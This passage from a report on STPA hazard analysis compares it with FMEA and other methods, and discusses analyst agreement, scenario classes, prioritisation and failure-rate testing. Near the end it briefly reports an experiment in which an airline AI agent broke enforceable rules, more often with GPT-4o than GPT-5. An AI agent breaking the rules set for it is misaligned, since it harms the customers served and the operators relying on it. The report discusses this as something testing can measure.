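The first row, which the paper calls "recall", measures how long each method's list was and can't show how much STPA found that the other methods missed. Recall normally means the share of the real problems that a method finds, but nobody knew the full set of requirements. The three shares also add up to exactly 100%. The sum would be higher if two methods had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once in the total. Either the methods never overlapped, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted duplicates separately.

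The STPA lists were about 36% longer than the FMEA lists and took 23% more time, so STPA produced only about 10% more requirements per minute. However, the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with a later deadline.

The differences in list length were statistically significant, but they are based on nine group lists, three for each method, rather than 21 independent results. Students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner wanted to repeat the comparison with safety experts in industry.

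### A collision-avoidance system with 30 hazards

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) write in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods like FMEA came from people who had presented STPA or helped develop it. They made their own comparison on a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher did the STPA, and another, with 20 years of industry experience, did the FMEA without seeing the STPA results. They estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

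The STPA found 22 hazards. The FMEA listed 21, but it split two of the STPA's hazards into two entries each, so it found 19 distinct hazards. Of the 30 distinct hazards found in total, both methods found 11, only the STPA found another 11, and only the FMEA found eight. (The figure for STPA-only hazards is nine in the paper's text, but its table lists 11.)

Only the STPA found that the car might brake for no reason after a false collision signal. But it missed a failure with one of the highest priority scores in the FMEA, in which the driver's manual braking does not take over from the automatic braking. It also missed an attacker who impersonates a measuring device, which the FMEA included.

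STPA did better than the FMEA on causes, giving more detail, especially about messages that arrive late or not at all. Two of the hazards that only STPA found involved interactions between components, while none of the hazards that only the FMEA found did. But the FMEA found many software hazards, contrary to what some of STPA's supporters say about the older methods. Neither analysis found a hazard caused by human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

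Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods gave similar results and complemented each other. Only one analyst applied each method, so some of the differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods.

### Comparisons from industry

The results most favourable to STPA come from aerospace and defence. Sulaman and colleagues describe a study of a Japanese cargo spacecraft in which STPA found every cause in the fault trees used for its certification, plus others involving software and system design. In a study of a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, STPA led to 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses. Leveson and Thomas were among the researchers in both studies. The official analyses already existed, so a second analysis by any method might have found some of the additional problems.

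Slides from the Norwegian university NTNU describe an STPA of a US missile defence system that had already gone through standard hazard analyses. Two people worked on it for three months and found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months. The delay is good evidence that the flaws were serious, but weaker evidence that STPA finds more than FMEA, because no second pair of analysts spent three months re-examining the system with FMEA.

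Results from mining are less favourable. For *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues held three one-day workshops on automated and remote-controlled mining, each with eight or nine people from the industry. Participants tried a familiar hazard discussion (HAZID), a version of FMEA, a method called SAfER that examines how people make decisions, and STPA. They identified similar information with all four. On a five-point scale, they rated SAfER the most effective at 3.96, followed by STPA at 3.83, HAZID at 3.78 and FMEA at 3.70. They found STPA the hardest to learn.

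These differences are small, and they measure opinions rather than hazards found. STPA also came last on the workshop schedule, when participants had already discussed the same system three times and were probably tired. They liked its control diagram, and one of them said it helped the team agree on how the system worked. Hassall and colleagues also reviewed earlier research, where they found the comparisons between traditional and newer methods "quite equivocal", and they recommend combining methods.

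*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* by McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) compared STPA with three other systems-based methods, including FRAM. Four analysts each applied a different method to an invented workplace, and the researchers scored the results against a benchmark analysis. STPA found the largest share of the benchmark's risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. Scoring against a benchmark is better than counting the entries each method produces, but the benchmark was itself an analysis, not a record of accidents. The study also had only one analyst per method and didn't include FMEA or fault trees.

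### Would two teams find the same things?

A comparison based on one team means little if two teams can apply STPA to the same product and get very different unsafe control actions (UCAs). The best-documented evidence on whether analysts agree comes from CAST, a related method that uses the same accident model to explain accidents after they happen. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), safety practitioners analysed the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They received a finished control structure and a list of 17 contributing factors, and had to match each factor to a control or feedback link and classify what had gone wrong there.

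Ten experienced practitioners using STPA typically matched each other's answers only 57% of the time, compared with 42% for two rival methods. When all 30 participants in the study repeated the exercise a month later, they matched their own earlier answers 54% of the time on average. An earlier study of a ferry disaster found 65% overlap between analysts who used CAST.

STPA analysts have to draw the control structure and write the UCAs themselves, so their agreement could well be lower. In tests where people repeated an STPA, consistency was also only weak to moderate. But the participants in the Uber exercise worked alone for an hour after brief training, whereas a real team has more time and can discuss disagreements. Nobody appears to have measured whether two independent teams get the same UCAs for a machine-learning product.

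The *STPA Primer* describes a way to make UCAs more systematic. The analyst lists the variables that determine whether a command is safe, then goes through every combination of their values. For a train door, the variables are whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform and whether someone is in the doorway. Each has two values, so there are

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations.

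The *Primer* uses only six rows to cover every combination of the variables when it considers the danger of not opening the doors. One row covers the eight combinations in which the train is moving, because it is safer to keep the doors closed in all of them. Two teams that use the same variables and values will consider the same situations, but teams may choose different variables or forget a value, such as a partly open door.

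### Four classes of loss scenario

Finding loss scenarios, the last step of STPA, has depended even more on the analyst. Thomas wrote in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012) that STPA had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) presents a stricter procedure for this step, with four classes of scenario.

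Thomas illustrates it with the Mars Polar Lander, whose computer could shut off the engine while the spacecraft was still in the air. This report adds the examples for classes 3 and 4 below.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller gets correct information but still gives an unsafe command | The sensors show that the lander is in the air, but the computer shuts off the engine |
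| 2 | The controller gives an unsafe command because its information is wrong or missing | The legs vibrate as they unfold, so the sensors report a landing and the computer shuts off the engine |
| 3 | The controller acts correctly, but the command doesn't arrive properly | The computer keeps the engine on, but an electrical fault sends a shut-off signal |
| 4 | The correct command arrives, but the process still behaves unsafely | The engine receives the right command but stops because its fuel line is blocked |

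The analyst writes a broad scenario for each class and looks for a design change that would prevent it. The analyst works out the detailed causes only if there is no such change. This saves effort, and a class with no scenarios is easy to notice. In class 1, for instance, the analyst asks why the controller would make that decision and considers the controller's responsibilities, rules and process model, and any conflicting information.

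That question is much harder to answer for a neural network without testing. If a car doesn't brake although the camera image clearly shows a pedestrian, the failure belongs in class 1, but the class doesn't explain the mistake.

Thomas lists 14 applications since 2016 and reports that the new procedure found previously overlooked scenarios in every case. Some of these may have been found because the system was analysed a second time. Thomas also reports that results are more repeatable and depend less on who does the analysis, but these are a developer's observations, not results from a controlled comparison. He lists two drawbacks: the procedure has more rules and takes longer to learn. A direct test would give several teams the same unsafe control actions, have half of them use the new procedure, and measure how much their scenarios overlap.

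### Long lists without likelihoods

Basic STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, so it gives a team with hundreds of UCAs little help in deciding what to fix first. Sulaman and colleagues consider FMEA's ranking step an advantage.

Leveson argues that the assumptions standard probabilistic risk assessment makes about the causes of accidents are no longer complete. A risk estimate that leaves out flawed requirements can be precise and still much too low. In the strict version of STPA, designers must deal with every scenario because the stakeholders have already said they won't accept the losses. Jeffrey Snover of Google calls this view "absolutist".

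Google's service engineers normally work with an error budget, an agreed amount of failure allowed before a service's developers must stop releasing changes. Snover says this doesn't work for losses such as a privacy breach, where no amount is acceptable. Theo Klein agrees that every loss is unacceptable by definition, but the Google Maps engineers still have to decide what to fix first. They consider probabilities too hard to estimate without many samples, so they rank scenarios mainly by the cost of prevention. They hope to remove, say, 80% of the problems for 20% of the cost.

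Ranking fixes by how much work they take is practical, but it can produce a bad order. In an invented example, one fix takes a day and prevents a failure that would happen once in 20 years, while another takes ten days and prevents a failure that would happen every month. The one-day fix would rank first, even though the ten-day fix prevents 24 times as many failures per day of work. Their other criterion, the number of ways a scenario can occur, isn't a reliable guide either, because it depends on how finely the analysts divide the causes.

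Nuclear engineers have also tried ranking the UCAs from an STPA by putting them into fault trees. Rough likelihoods are often easier to get for a machine-learning product's mistakes than for a one-off design flaw, because developers can run the model thousands of times and count the mistakes.

### Whose judgement goes into the table

What STPA finds also depends on what the analysts know and value. The train-door table has a row for a fire on a moving train. Opening the doors could let passengers fall out, but keeping them closed could trap passengers in the smoke. The *Primer* marks opening them as hazardous and suggests letting passengers escape into the next carriage. An analyst who had investigated train fires might judge the row differently. Another row, in which the doors stay closed when the train stops at a platform, counts as safe only because the analysts didn't list inconvenience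 as a loss.

Sulaman and colleagues point out that every stage of any hazard analysis, not just STPA, involves judgement, and that two analysts with the same information will probably get different results. A reasonable defence of STPA is that it records the losses and the judgements so that other people can dispute them, but this only helps if those people see the analysis. For example, the interviews with Instagram users led the analyst to change a hazard that was already written.

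It is less clear how to represent group decisions. Suppose five managers in a launch meeting each have doubts about a product but take the others' silence for agreement. A diagram that shows the meeting as one controller omits those doubts, but if it shows five controllers, none of them gives the launch command. Social influence is also hard to represent as control, because a friend who makes a rumour believable isn't trying to keep anything within limits.

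Analysts can partly deal with this by treating other people's opinions as inputs to a controller's process model. In the launch meeting, a possible UCA is that a manager doesn't object when they have evidence that the product is unsafe, and the loss scenario is that they interpret silence as agreement. Researchers are also extending the method, and Thomas's list of applications includes a 2024 dissertation by Andrew Kopeikin on teams of controllers that work together. Still, the analyst has to notice the influence first, and an ordinary control diagram has no arrow for it.

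### When a finished analysis looks complete

A full STPA table can make people too confident that the analysis is complete. In the collision-avoidance study, the researcher who did the STPA wrote afterwards that it had produced an almost complete set of hazards and causes. But it had missed eight of the 30 hazards that the two analyses found between them, and both may have missed others.

Thomas says the new scenario procedure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage, like the one claimed for the four UCA types. Such a proof can show that the analyst considered every class for every command in the diagram, but not that the diagram includes every controller or that the answers are right. An STPA of an image generator could have an entry in every cell and still leave out the language model that rewrites users' prompts.

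Supporters of STPA can reply that its structure makes gaps easier to find. A reviewer can trace each UCA to a hazard, look for empty classes, or audit the work against SAE J3307, as Thomas and Young did. That is better than an unstructured list, but these checks mostly show whether the team followed the method. A company that wants to know what its analysis missed should also compare it with test results and incidents, and publish the misses, as the hospital in Würzburg did for its FMEA.

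### How often the unsafe action occurs

An analyst can use STPA to establish that an emergency brake might fail to stop for a pedestrian at night, but needs tests or records from real use to learn whether this happens once in ten encounters or once in a million. Whether a company should launch the product may depend on that rate.

Even a clean test leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the brake works in 300 independent trials with pedestrians at night. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of getting 300 successes in a row would be

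0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The trials are therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is below one in 10,000. Showing the lower rate with the same confidence would take about 30,000 failure-free trials.

Testing can also compare two versions of a model. In the airline experiment by Hong and colleagues, the agent broke enforceable rules much less often with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. An STPA of the agent could list the same UCAs for both models, because the tools, rules and customers are the same. Developers who retrain a model every month need tests to find out whether a change has made it more dangerous.

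Tests sometimes reveal problems that no analyst thought of, too, such as the dust cloud that slowed PlusAI's truck.

A measured error rate applies only to the situations tested, and an average over all roads can hide the errors most likely to cause a crash. The context in a UCA, such as a car close behind the truck, gives testers a reason to count those errors separately.
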